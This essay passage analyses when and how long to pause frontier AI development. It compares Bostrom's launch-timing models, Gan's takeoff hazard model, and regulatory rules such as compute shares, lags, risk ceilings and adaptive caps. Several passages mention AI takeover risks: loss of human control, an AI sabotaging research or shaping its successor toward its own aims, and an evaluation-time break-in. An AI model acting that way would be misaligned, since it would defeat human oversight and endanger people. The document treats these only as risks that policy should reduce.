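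Bostrom introduces risk aversion by observing that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Based on estimates from health economics, he gives a life of *x* discounted, quality-adjusted years a value proportional to x^0.74. Someone with these preferences would need a 60 percent chance of winning to take the bet. In the version with discounting and better lives, this risk aversion lowers the break-even risk for an immediate launch from 72 percent to about 61 percent. Bostrom calls the overall effect modest, and in this model it is. But researchers presumably measured these preferences over lifespans that people can imagine, and nobody knows whether they hold for a choice between dying now and living for centuries.

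In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that in some of Bostrom's cases the best choice is to launch immediately even at a 95 percent risk. He is right about the figure, but it appears only where safety work achieves nothing. In the same case, with 3 percent discounting and no improvement in quality, the best choice is never to launch. So the answers depend heavily on assumptions about patience that have little to do with AI.

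### Growth at a yearly risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones analysed the problem in terms of income instead of lifespan. His 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma* assumes that AI speeds up economic growth but has a constant chance of causing human extinction each year it runs. A planner decides how many years to run it. According to Bostrom's summary, the best number of years depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the planner accepts much more total risk if AI also lowers death rates.

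A simple version with round numbers shows why. Suppose that AI raises growth from zero to 10 percent a year, that the yearly chance of extinction is 1 percent, and that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. When the planner stops the AI, both growth and the danger end. She should keep running it as long as

g > δ × v

where *g* is the growth rate, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. The condition holds at first, since 10 percent is more than 1 percent times six. But *v* rises as people get richer, because another purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on γ, the measure of diminishing returns from consumption that Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use.

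| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption when it stops | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4 percent |

People who agree about the growth and the danger can therefore disagree by a factor of ten about how long to run the technology. When γ is 2, the benefit from consumption has a ceiling. In this example, unlimited wealth would make a year of life only one-sixth better than it is today, so even gaining it immediately would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

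Longer life has no such ceiling if people value later years as much as earlier ones. If AI doubled the time everyone had left without making anyone richer, the break-even risk of extinction would be 50 percent. Adding unlimited wealth would raise that only to 57 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite estimates of γ above 1. If the true value is 2 or more, economic growth alone is a weak reason to accept a risk of extinction. The case for speed then depends almost entirely on medicine, so it is subject to the doubts about whether the 1,400 years would arrive.

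In a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Houlden summarised Jones's paper and explored cases where the economy also grows without AI or where pausing or investment makes AI safer. In the example with γ at 1, if the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI and the planner discounts the future at 2 percent, the best running time falls from 40 years to 10, because stopping no longer means giving up all growth.

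Making AI safer can raise the total risk of extinction, because a planner may respond by running the AI for longer. If research halved the yearly chance of extinction, a planner with γ at 1 would run the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the total risk would rise from 33 percent to 50. With γ at 2, it would rise only from 4.4 to 5.3 percent. Running the AI for longer is rational on the planner's assumptions, but anyone who wants research to reduce the total risk would also need to limit how long or how widely people use AI.

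### Counting the generations to come

In Jones's model, stopping gives up the growth for good, so both what the planner loses by stopping and what she risks by continuing last as long as humanity does. A delay only postpones the benefits. Bostrom showed in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that on the impersonal view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. Suppose a good future would last a million equally valuable years. Starting one year later loses a millionth of the total, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth in expectation. That reduction is worth a delay of up to 10,000 years, if the delay creates no new danger.

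Waiting does create some danger, which Binder's rule takes into account. The next table applies the rule with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and compares the results with Bostrom's person-affecting model:

| Starting risk and yearly fall | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait if future generations count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent, falling 10 percent a year | 8 months | 29 years |
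| 50 percent, falling 1 percent a year | none | 170 years |

In the second case, the long wait raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 percent to about 77 percent, but everyone now alive would die before the launch. Both answers are arithmetically correct, and they differ only in whether the death of every living person from ordinary causes is counted as the main loss or a small one.

The impersonal view still doesn't require zero risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

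Häggström finds Bostrom's restriction to living people very uncharacteristic, because Bostrom's earlier work helped found the case for putting the far future first. In 2013, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström accuses him of setting up a motte-and-bailey argument, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Häggström says Bostrom can argue for haste and then tell critics that he was only working out what one view implies.

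The accusation is partly fair. Bostrom's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for building superintelligence, and a policymaker who saw only that comparison could easily miss that it depends on leaving out everyone who comes later. But he puts "existing people" in his title, opens the conclusion by naming the person-affecting view, and says that his analysis does not support any particular policy. He has also told readers that he would not endorse that view all things considered, and he sees it as one of the competing views in a "moral parliament."

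### What living people want

Häggström also argues that Bostrom has misjudged the people he does count. Most of Bostrom's analysis measures how long and how well they live, and largely sets aside what else they want. Many people want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue. Häggström guesses that an average person would turn down a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. He cites no survey, but Bostrom's models don't rule this out.

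Bostrom expects the effects of concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because an old person might accept a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while a young person might want an earlier one for a grandparent's. That may hold for love between people now alive, but it doesn't cover grandchildren who are not yet born, or the wish for there to still be people in 200 years.

Readers who replied to Bostrom disagreed about how strong that wish is. Some pointed to falling birth rates and to voters who prefer cheap fuel to a stable climate. Others pointed to rules requiring nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years. Bostrom thinks governments may on balance take from later generations, since they borrow heavily to pay for present consumption. All this suggests that people care much less about the future than about themselves, but not that they are indifferent to human extinction.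 A small amount of concern is enough to change the answer.

Suppose the risk of extinction from launching starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year. In the model without discounting, people now alive should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32 percent, and can then expect to live 774 years on average. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of everyone who comes later, they could wait about 22 years, launch at a risk of 16 percent, and still expect to live almost 700 years. They can halve the risk while giving up only a tenth of their expected lifespan because expected lifespan changes slowly with the length of the wait near the best date.

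The surgery analogy also raises the question of who decides, because a patient consents to her own operation, whereas a launch would affect everyone. Häggström would require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom told a reader who made a similar point that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it.

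Consent doesn't obviously favour waiting, though, because nobody asks the dying whether they agree to a delay. For them, the delay is as irreversible as a catastrophe. In the land model, a government that waits too long loses some harvests but can still clear the forest later. A government that delays superintelligence and then learns that it was safe can also still launch it, but the people who died in the meantime won't benefit.

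## When in development a pause is worth most

A year's pause delays the benefits of AI by a year whenever it happens, but how much it improves safety depends on the timing. Researchers have only weaker systems to study during an early pause, while by the time of a late one, existing systems may already be dangerous and there is less development left for new safety methods to protect. Bostrom recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before launching it. By contrast, Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that a month of pause is usually worth more earlier than later.

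### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom's multiphase model splits the time before a launch in two. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an AGI they could launch, and Phase 2 is any further time they choose to wait. Safety progress in Phase 2 is fast at first and then slows, as in his testing model, while Phase 1 brings only moderate progress. One of his scenarios uses these rates:

| Phase | What researchers are doing | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk left at the end, if it was 100 when AGI arrived |
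|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Studying weaker systems | Up to 20 years | 5 percent | 100 |
| 2a | Probing and adjusting the finished system | 3.6 months | 70 percent | 70 |
| 2b | Continuing with the help of advanced AI tools | 1 year | 25 percent | 52 |
| 2c | Working on harder problems | 5 years | 5 percent | 40 |
| 2d | Doing fundamental research | No limit | 2 percent | Falls slowly |

Nobody has measured any of these rates, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his specific numbers. If the system already exists, his formulas give these pauses:

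| Risk when AGI arrives | Best pause with 3 percent discounting | Best pause if life is also twice as good after launch and people are risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | none | none |
| 5 percent | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 20 percent | 16 months | 16 months |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 16 months |
| 80 percent | 6.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 95 percent | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Many of the pauses end exactly when a phase ends, because the benefit of another month suddenly drops then. Someone who starts with a risk of 20 percent would launch after 16 months, when the risk is about 10 percent.

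The rates also explain why Bostrom recommends hurrying through Phase 1. Five years of research on weaker systems removes 23 percent of the risk, while 16 months with the finished system removes 48 percent. If the launch is fixed at five years from now and developers spend all that time building the system, 77 percent of today's risk remains. If they instead build it in three years and eight months and study it for the other 16 months, 43 percent remains. When Bostrom lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1, the best plan in many of his scenarios is to launch earlier than the default date.

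This comparison assumes that building the system faster doesn't make it more dangerous and that no AI catastrophe can happen before the launch.

Bostrom considers what happens if AI just short of AGI makes the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled when AGI arrived, the 3.9-year pause in the table would shrink to 16 months. Researchers would still use the two fast phases, but the slower work would no longer be worth the deaths.

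The advice to pause briefly depends on counting only people alive today. If future generations count too, Binder's rule with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year gives a pause of about 78 years when the risk starts at 50 percent. Someone prepared to wait that long should spend most of the extra time before building the system, since at Bostrom's rates the risk falls by 5 percent a year in Phase 1 and only 2 percent a year at the end of Phase 2. Bostrom doesn't examine a longer Phase 1, because his decision-maker can only shorten it.

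### Gan's takeoff scenario

Gan's scenario starts with what the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of software engineering by itself, and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work. The AI Futures Project estimates that this period, called the takeoff, would last 18 months at full speed.

A company keeps its usual split of computing power throughout, with half for capability research and 5 percent for safety research, and its total computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles the speed of that research, and the AI itself makes the research up to ten times faster as it improves. Progress is therefore slow at first and very fast at the end. On a capability scale from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end, the company passes the halfway point in month 15 and covers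 the rest in the last three months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later system less dangerous. With F as capability, h as state hazard and k as step hazard, the hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, since researchers can learn by watching systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of computing power. Raising that share from 5 to 55 percent therefore makes learning only 2.16 times as fast.

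Two judgments by the AI Futures Project determine the main numbers. The first is that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe (a cumulative hazard of 1.386), meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The second is that a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, would lower that chance to 40 percent (a cumulative hazard of 0.511).

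To estimate safety productivity from the second judgment, Gan treats the regime as if it were a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual 5 percent share. For that pause to lower the risk to 40 percent, each month would have to add 0.0861 to S, removing 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

Gan assumed that conversion, so his model can't be independent evidence that an early pause would cut the risk so much. If he had matched the 40 percent to a late pause, he would have had to assume that research was more productive. But the conversion doesn't determine which months are worth most. If each month of research adds the same amount of knowledge and none of it goes out of date, pausing at the start is best whatever that amount is.

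### What one month is worth

Gan calculates the value of a month's pause from three quantities. Let *m* be the knowledge gained in the month, *A* the cumulative hazard still ahead, and *w* the monthly hazard of standing still. During the pause, the company runs the hazard *w*. Afterwards, the new knowledge multiplies all the remaining hazard by e^(−m), which is close to 1 − m when *m* is small, so it saves about m × A. The net value of the month is

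v = m × A − w

The formula assumes that the company resumes the development path it would otherwise have followed, at the same pace. At the start of the takeoff, with safety research at its usual share, the value is

0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117

A one-month pause therefore removes 0.117 from a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Each further month removes less, because earlier months have already lowered the hazard. Twelve months remove 0.875 in total, about 7.5 times as much as the first month alone. This lowers the cumulative hazard to 0.511 and the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent.

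The same calculation gives very different results later in the takeoff:

| Month | Hazard still ahead (A) | Monthly hazard of standing still (w) | Value of a month's pause (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | +0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.005 | +0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | +0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | +0.039 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of pausing turns negative at month 15.9. By then, the company already has a dangerous system and less hazard left to reduce. If it moves computing power from capability research to safety research during the pause, a one-month pause is worth 0.255 at the start and stays worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

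Pausing too early is a much smaller mistake here than pausing too late. A company that stops at the start instead of at month 6 loses nothing, and one that does the reverse loses about 5 percent of a month's value. But a company that plans to pause at month 15 and acts two months late makes the situation worse. It would also have to recognise month 15 when it came, just as capability was starting to rise fastest.

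### When waiting is better

A month of pause can become more valuable as development proceeds if stronger AI makes safety research more productive or if early knowledge goes out of date. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which capability research stops and its computing power goes to safety research. The company then follows the same development path it would have followed without the pause.

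| Safety productivity by the end of the takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30 percent | 27 percent |

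Tripling productivity alone isn't enough to justify waiting. Losing half of the early knowledge moves the best date by two months, but choosing that date lowers the risk by only 0.03 percentage points. Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both happen.

An example with invented numbers shows why a later pause must remove a larger share of the remaining hazard to be better than a pause now. Suppose the hazard ahead is 1.3, of which 0.3 comes before some later date and 1.0 after it, and a pause now would halve both parts, removing 0.65. A pause at the later date can reduce only the 1.0, so it must remove more than 65 percent of that to be better. If the risk during a pause has grown by then, the later pause must remove even more.

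In the bottom row of the table, a pause at the wrong time still lowers the risk by 45 points, and choosing the best time lowers it by only 3 more. Month 9.2 is halfway through the takeoff by the calendar, but by then the company has covered only about 18 percent of the capability range. So even on the assumptions in Gan's table that most favour waiting, the best pause comes well before the last stage that Bostrom recommends.

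A slower takeoff leaves more time to wait before pausing. If it lasts 36 months instead of 18 and the other judgments stay the same, the best time to start the pause in the bottom row moves to month 26, when the company has covered about a quarter of the capability range. Pausing then leaves a 25 percent risk, compared with 31 percent for pausing immediately.

### Why the two answers differ

Under Bostrom's assumptions, Gan's formula gives Bostrom's answer. If AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, a pause before then adds no AI hazard, so *w* is zero. Until launch, only safety research changes the hazard ahead, *A*. The best month for a pause is then the one in which researchers learn fastest. In Bostrom's scenario, learning becomes about 23 times as fast on the day the system exists, when the yearly fall in risk jumps from 5 to 70 percent. In Gan's table, learning speeds up gradually,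 to at most three times its original rate.

At the other extreme, the hazard from standing still just before the end of Gan's takeoff is about 0.6 a month. A brief pause before launch would be one of the worst policies available, because even with extra safety research, a one-month pause would have a more than 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, which is evidence that a system can do harm before its release. But Gan's assumption is too strong for a well-run pause. In his model, state hazard depends on the capability of the company's strongest system, so the company can't lower it by taking that system out of use. A real company could return customers to an older model and keep the newest one disconnected from the internet while researchers studied it. If this containment worked, late pauses would be much safer than they are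 in Gan's model. The disagreement about when to pause is therefore partly about how well a company can contain a system it doesn't yet trust.

The best time to pause also depends on how long knowledge stays useful. Gan's main scenario assumes that everything researchers learn at the start protects equally well against AI that outperforms the best experts. Experiments by Chen and colleagues mildly support this assumption, but only for ordinary faults in small models. The table shows how much the answer could change if the lessons became less useful.

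The models also differ on when the danger ends. Gan counts hazard only until the takeoff ends, assuming that an expert-level AI still under human control could help align its successors. If the danger continues after that, knowledge gained late in the takeoff protects against all the later danger too, and delay near the end becomes more valuable. Bostrom is concerned with the launch of superintelligence, which might well come after Gan's scenario ends.

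"Early" also means different things in the two models. Gan's model starts when AI can already do all of software engineering, while Bostrom's starts today. So neither author shows that pausing today would be better than pausing at the Automated Coder. Bostrom might even accept a pause at that milestone as a fairly late one, since researchers would have a very capable system to study and to help them.

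Bostrom and Gan recommend pauses of different lengths because they count different losses and make different assumptions about research. Bostrom subtracts the lives of people who die while waiting and assumes that research soon slows down. Gan looks for the lowest chance of catastrophe, reports separately what customers lose, and assumes that each month of research in a pause adds as much knowledge as the one before. In Gan's analysis, therefore, if the longest permitted pause is worthwhile, no shorter one is better.

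Politics could also be a reason to delay a pause. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. Gan's calculation leaves this out, since the company in his model pauses only once and obeys the rule. If the public will tolerate only one pause, saving it has option value, especially while nobody knows whether stronger AI will make safety research more productive. That value disappears if people don't recognise the right moment until it has passed.

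### Computing power that accumulates during a pause

The value-of-a-month formula assumes that development resumes at its old pace. But a pause in training doesn't stop companies from buying chips. If computing power doubles every six months, a company that waits a year has four times as much when it starts again. This build-up, usually called *compute overhang*, could let the company rush through the stages it had postponed.

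Gan calculates the effect for a company that pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff and then returns to using half of its computing power for capability research. At first the company develops twice as fast as it otherwise would have, and by the end about 35 percent faster. The rest of the takeoff lasts about 11 months instead of 18, so the company finishes only 5.2 months late.

This rush can lower the risk even if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a one-year pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the first system is not very dangerous, while passing through the later levels more quickly saves 0.201 of state hazard. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent. If the pause starts after month 12.8, waiting adds more hazard than the rush saves, and the risk rises.

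The benefit depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If step hazard were convex, rising with the square of the speed, the faster advance would add about 0.29 of step hazard, and the same useless pause would raise the risk from 75 to about 78 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about convex hazards therefore matters as much for the months after a pause as for the pause itself.

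In Gan's safer alternative, the company *replays* its original path. With four times the computing power, it needs only 12.5 percent of the total to develop at the pace it would have had without the pause, and it can give the 37.5 percent this frees to safety research or customers. In the main scenario, a 12-month safety pause followed by a replay leaves a 15 percent risk. A similar pause that starts six weeks later and ends with a return to the full research share leaves a 20 percent risk, mostly because development is then faster and researchers have less time to learn. A rule for a pause should therefore also limit how fast development goes afterward.

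Chips could accumulate during a pause, and Bostrom points out that researchers may also keep finding better algorithms and that the world would miss the chance to adapt to weaker systems before stronger ones arrived. In an extreme case, hardware might improve so much that people could run dangerous systems on ordinary consumer computers, which would make any rule very hard to enforce. A limit on the computing power a company may devote to capability research can't address this problem.

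Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules are. But companies that expect a long pause might buy fewer chips, because they would earn less from new models, or more chips, to be ready when it ended. The size of the overhang depends on which response is stronger, and a government could influence it by limiting new data centres as well as training.

### The numbers behind the timing

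The main inputs to both models are judgments. Bostrom chose his rates of safety progress to illustrate a pattern. Gan took the 75 and 40 percent risks from the AI Futures Project, split the hazard evenly between state and step hazard, and chose how quickly learning responds to computing power. He says his scenario's numbers are not estimates.

Others put the risk far lower than 75 percent. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median answers of 5 to 10 percent. These figures cover different events and periods, so they don't translate directly into a risk for an 18-month takeoff.

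A lower risk does not change the best date in Gan's timing table, because it reduces the danger of standing still and the danger ahead in the same proportion. It does change how much a pause achieves:

| Risk at full speed | Risk after an immediate 12-month safety pause | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 15 percent | 60 points |
| 25 percent | 3.3 percent | 22 points |
| 10 percent | 1.2 percent | 9 points |
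| 5 percent | 0.6 percent | 4 points |

These figures keep Gan's safety productivity, in the case where early knowledge stays useful, and scale down only the hazards. In the case where waiting until month 9.2 was best, starting the pause then instead of immediately lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points if the full-speed risk is 75 percent, and by about a third of a point if it is 10 percent. At 10 percent, the start date hardly matters, and the main question is whether a reduction of several points is worth a year's delay.

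## Rules for setting the pace when safety progress is uncertain

Nobody will know how productive safety research is until much of it is done. A regulator who wants to slow AI development therefore has to choose an *exercise rule*, which sets the evidence needed to go ahead, hold or stop, before she knows how well the rule will work. The term comes from finance, where exercising an option means making the purchase it allows. Committing to a rule early also makes it harder for a company to explain away a warning later.

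### Four ways to slow a company down

In August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the non-profit AI Futures Project, proposed four rules for American companies. A month earlier, the group had called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). That plan began with an international agreement, but the US government could impose the August rules alone. The group wrote the August rules in about a week and calls them tentative.

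The simplest rule is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. A company could comply by using all its computing power to serve customers. It could still make existing models cheaper to run, and generate and save training data for later. The group sees this rule as a stopgap.

A second option sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share. A company that used it for capability research would then be paying for results its competitors could use. But researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's real code if they had to publish it, so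 the group suggests starting with a safety share of 5 percent and allowing some exceptions. A company could also get around the customer share by selling computing power to an outside firm, having it generate training data, and buying the data back. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations.

A lag rule would let companies use an AI model for AI research only after a set period, such as nine months, had passed since it finished training. This would slow development most if AI is about to speed up its own improvement and make little difference otherwise, so sceptics of rapid self-improvement might accept it. It would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims.

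The last option is a risk ceiling, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. The group considers this the best rule in principle because it limits risk directly. A company could keep developing if it had good evidence of safety, and it would have a reason to choose a safer design even if that design needed ten times as much computing power.

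| Rule | What it fixes | What it lets vary | What an inspector has to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Capability, while it lasts | The risk from existing systems | That no chips train or improve models |
| Minimum shares | Computing power left for capability research | Total risk | What the chips are doing, and that the company publishes its safety research |
| Lag | The age of models that help with research | Total risk | Which model does each task, and whether the task counts as AI research |
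| Risk ceiling | The monthly chance of catastrophe | The dates of new systems | The chance of catastrophe itself |

The 1 percent figure comes from the group's example of a takeoff with a total risk of 40 percent, shared among three companies. If each company runs a 1 percent risk every month, the combined risk reaches 40 percent after about 17 months, or about 60 percent if the rule stretches the takeoff to 30 months. A regulator therefore can't tell how much total risk a monthly limit allows without knowing how many months it will apply.

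### When safety research disappoints

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan tests these rules in his 18-month takeoff, which carries a 75 percent risk at full speed. He sets each one so that no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late if safety research is as productive as he assumes. The minimum shares then leave 7.7 percent of computing power for capability research, and the lag is 21 months. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Gan keeps these settings and then makes safety research less productive:

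| Safety productivity | Minimum shares: delay and risk | Lag: delay and risk | Ceiling: delay and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 months, 16 percent | 12 months, 68 percent | 12 months, 65 percent |
| Half | 12 months, 40 percent | 12 months, 81 percent | 25 months, 82 percent |
| A quarter | 12 months, 60 percent | 12 months, 87 percent | 52 months, 95 percent |

Minimum shares and the lag fix the dates when systems arrive because, in this model, the pace of capability research depends only on chips and on the AI models that help with it. If safety research goes worse than expected, the systems arrive on the same dates but are more dangerous. Under the ceiling, they arrive later, because the company has to wait until its systems are safe enough to continue.

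The ceiling performs poorly, even though it limits risk directly, because the company spends so long near the limit. Gan assumes that the company develops at full speed until it reaches the limit in month 13, then slows just enough to stay there and moves the freed chips to safety research. Risk stays at nearly 5 percent a month for the next 17 months. With weaker safety research, it stays there for years, and the total risk exceeds the 75 percent risk of a full-speed takeoff, which ends sooner.

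That comparison holds the full-speed risk at 75 percent no matter how weak safety research is. If we instead hold fixed how dangerous the systems would be without any safety work, halving the productivity of safety research raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent. The ceiling lowers that to 88 percent, with a delay of 33 months. Whether the ceiling raises or lowers risk therefore depends on what we hold fixed, but the delay far exceeds a year in both cases.

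The AI Futures Project prefers the ceiling partly because minimum shares add most of their extra time early in the takeoff. It would rather have that time late, when going too fast is more dangerous and stronger AI can help with the research. Gan's results support this preference if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff. With each rule again set to cause a 12-month delay, the risk is then 10 percent under the ceiling and 12 percent under minimum shares. But minimum shares lower the risk in all ten versions of safety research he tries, by 15 to 71 percentage points, whereas the ceiling's effect ranges from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase.

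All ten versions assume that safety research is at least somewhat effective. If it has no effect, minimum shares raise the risk from 75 to about 80 percent and the lag raises it to 92 percent, because both keep people exposed to dangerous systems for longer.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In these calculations, the regulator cannot change the rule as she learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a cap that does change. In their model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period, where scale can mean development or use. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the stakes grow with scale. People learn both as scale increases and as time passes, and some side effects may appear only after the technology has been in use for a while. The firm can increase the scale but never reduce it.

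Suppose a technology can be used for two periods and has a 25 percent chance of being harmful. In each period, each unit of scale gains 10 if the technology is beneficial and loses 20 if it is harmful. Full scale is two units. If people use at least one unit in the first period, they learn before the second whether the technology is harmful. These numbers are invented, and benefits count equally in both periods.

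| Plan | Total if beneficial | Total if harmful | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | 40 | −80 | 10 |
| Half scale, then full scale only if beneficial | 30 | −40 | 12.5 |
| Nothing, then full scale | 20 | −40 | 5 |

Compared with going straight to full scale, going slowly gives up 10 if the technology turns out well and saves 40 if it turns out badly. Going slowly is better because developers learn the same thing on either path, but only on the slower one can they still act on it. Doing nothing in the first period is the worst option because nobody learns anything.

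A firm that bears only a fifth of the harm prefers going to full scale at once, which is worth 26 to it, over starting at half scale, which is worth 20.5. The regulator can prevent this by capping the first period at half scale. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's general rule, she sets the cap at the path she would choose, given what she knows, if she controlled the technology herself. The firm may go slower without penalty, and the cap changes as she learns more.

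Their first theorem covers a regulator who doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly how much more it likes risk than society does. No other rule, including any tax, gives her a better result in the worst case than the cap. The worst case is a firm that knows nothing she doesn't, and the cap then achieves what she could by running the technology herself. A firm that knows more may stop below the cap. Society gains when it does, because a firm that likes risk more than society does would hold back only if it had seen bad news.

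Other rules can match this guarantee, such as paying the firm to scale up to the cap. But the payment could keep the firm scaling up after it had privately seen bad news, so the regulator would later do better to cancel it. The second theorem shows that, among the rules with the best guarantee, only the adaptive cap never gives her such a reason to switch. The proof requires a finite number of possible technology levels, which is a minor restriction. The result matters because a firm that expects the regulator to change her mind can plan around the change.

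A tax and a hard cap both discourage scaling, but a tax may let a firm continue for too long. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) found that under many taxes, the worst case is a firm that becomes slightly more optimistic each month because nothing has gone wrong yet. It is just optimistic enough to keep going when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. This pattern is likely when harms are rare and extreme, as they would be with loss of control.

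The guarantee holds however the firm might learn, but it takes as given the regulator's own estimate of the chance of harm. In the example, she should impose no cap if that chance is below 20 percent, a cap at half scale if it is between 20 and about 43 percent, and a ban if it is higher. Regulators who disagree about the danger could therefore set very different limits, each with the best possible guarantee on its own assumptions. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

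The assumption that scale never falls is also too strict for some of what AI companies do, since a company can withdraw a product or disconnect an AI system. It is more accurate for knowledge of how to build such a system. Because the formal model has only two possible states, it leaves out technologies that are safe at one level and dangerous at the next, as frontier AI may be.

Their model includes safety research only in an extension, where a harmful technology can become beneficial over time at a rate that does not rise with scale. An adaptive cap is still the best rule in that case, but the regulator has to know the rate to set the cap.

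### Promising a ceiling and a date

Gan's main question is what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator might want to guarantee both a risk ceiling and a *development deadline*, under which no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late. Gan takes the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if American development stopped.

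The two promises conflict because a company needs enough safety knowledge to meet a strict ceiling, and the deadline limits the time it has to build that knowledge. In Gan's scenario, the strongest system at the end of the takeoff would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety research, which means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. To meet the ceiling of 0.0492, researchers have to cut that hazard 57-fold, or halve it about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, a company that puts every chip into safety research halves the hazard every 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 months to reach the ceiling.

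The deadline allows 30 months, made up of the 18 that the takeoff lasts at full speed and 12 of delay. Let *a* be the true productivity of safety research as a fraction of the assumed value. The company can keep both promises only if

17.2 / a ≤ 30

or *a* is at least 0.57. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the company needs more than 34 months, and no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. The regulator would have to allow more than 16 months of delay or raise the ceiling to at least 0.082 a month, about 2.7 percent per company.

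Rearranging the work doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes that every chip is used for safety work for all 30 months. That would leave no chips for development, so 0.57 is a minimum, and more may be needed.

### Learn, then replay

Gan then looks for a plan that works at a productivity close to that minimum. In "learn, then replay", the company stops development at the start of the takeoff and puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months. It then replays its original development path, which by that time takes only 12.5 percent of its chips, and keeps the rest on safety research until the takeoff ends in month 30.

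Researchers can keep both promises with this plan if *a* is at least 0.69. The plan needs more than the minimum mainly because advancing to a stronger system adds step hazard, which the minimum doesn't include. At the last stage, step hazard doubles the total, so researchers have to halve it once more. Gan doesn't know whether a better plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

The plan leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity and an 8 percent chance at a productivity of 0.69. The company that slowed just enough to stay at the same ceiling left a 65 percent chance. Total risk therefore depends much more on how early the company starts its safety work than on the ceiling alone.

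Customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan estimates the value of the services they would have received, counting better models as worth more and allowing for diminishing returns. Under the plan, they lose 13 percent of that value over five years. The loss is this small because computing power doubles every six months, so services in the first two years are worth only about 7 percent of the five-year total. Over the first two years alone, the loss is 100 percent. If the takeoff would have lasted 36 months at full speed, customers wait four years and the five-year loss rises to 43 percent.

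Thirteen percent is probably too low, because a company with no customers for two and a half years would have trouble paying for the growth in computing power that Gan assumes.

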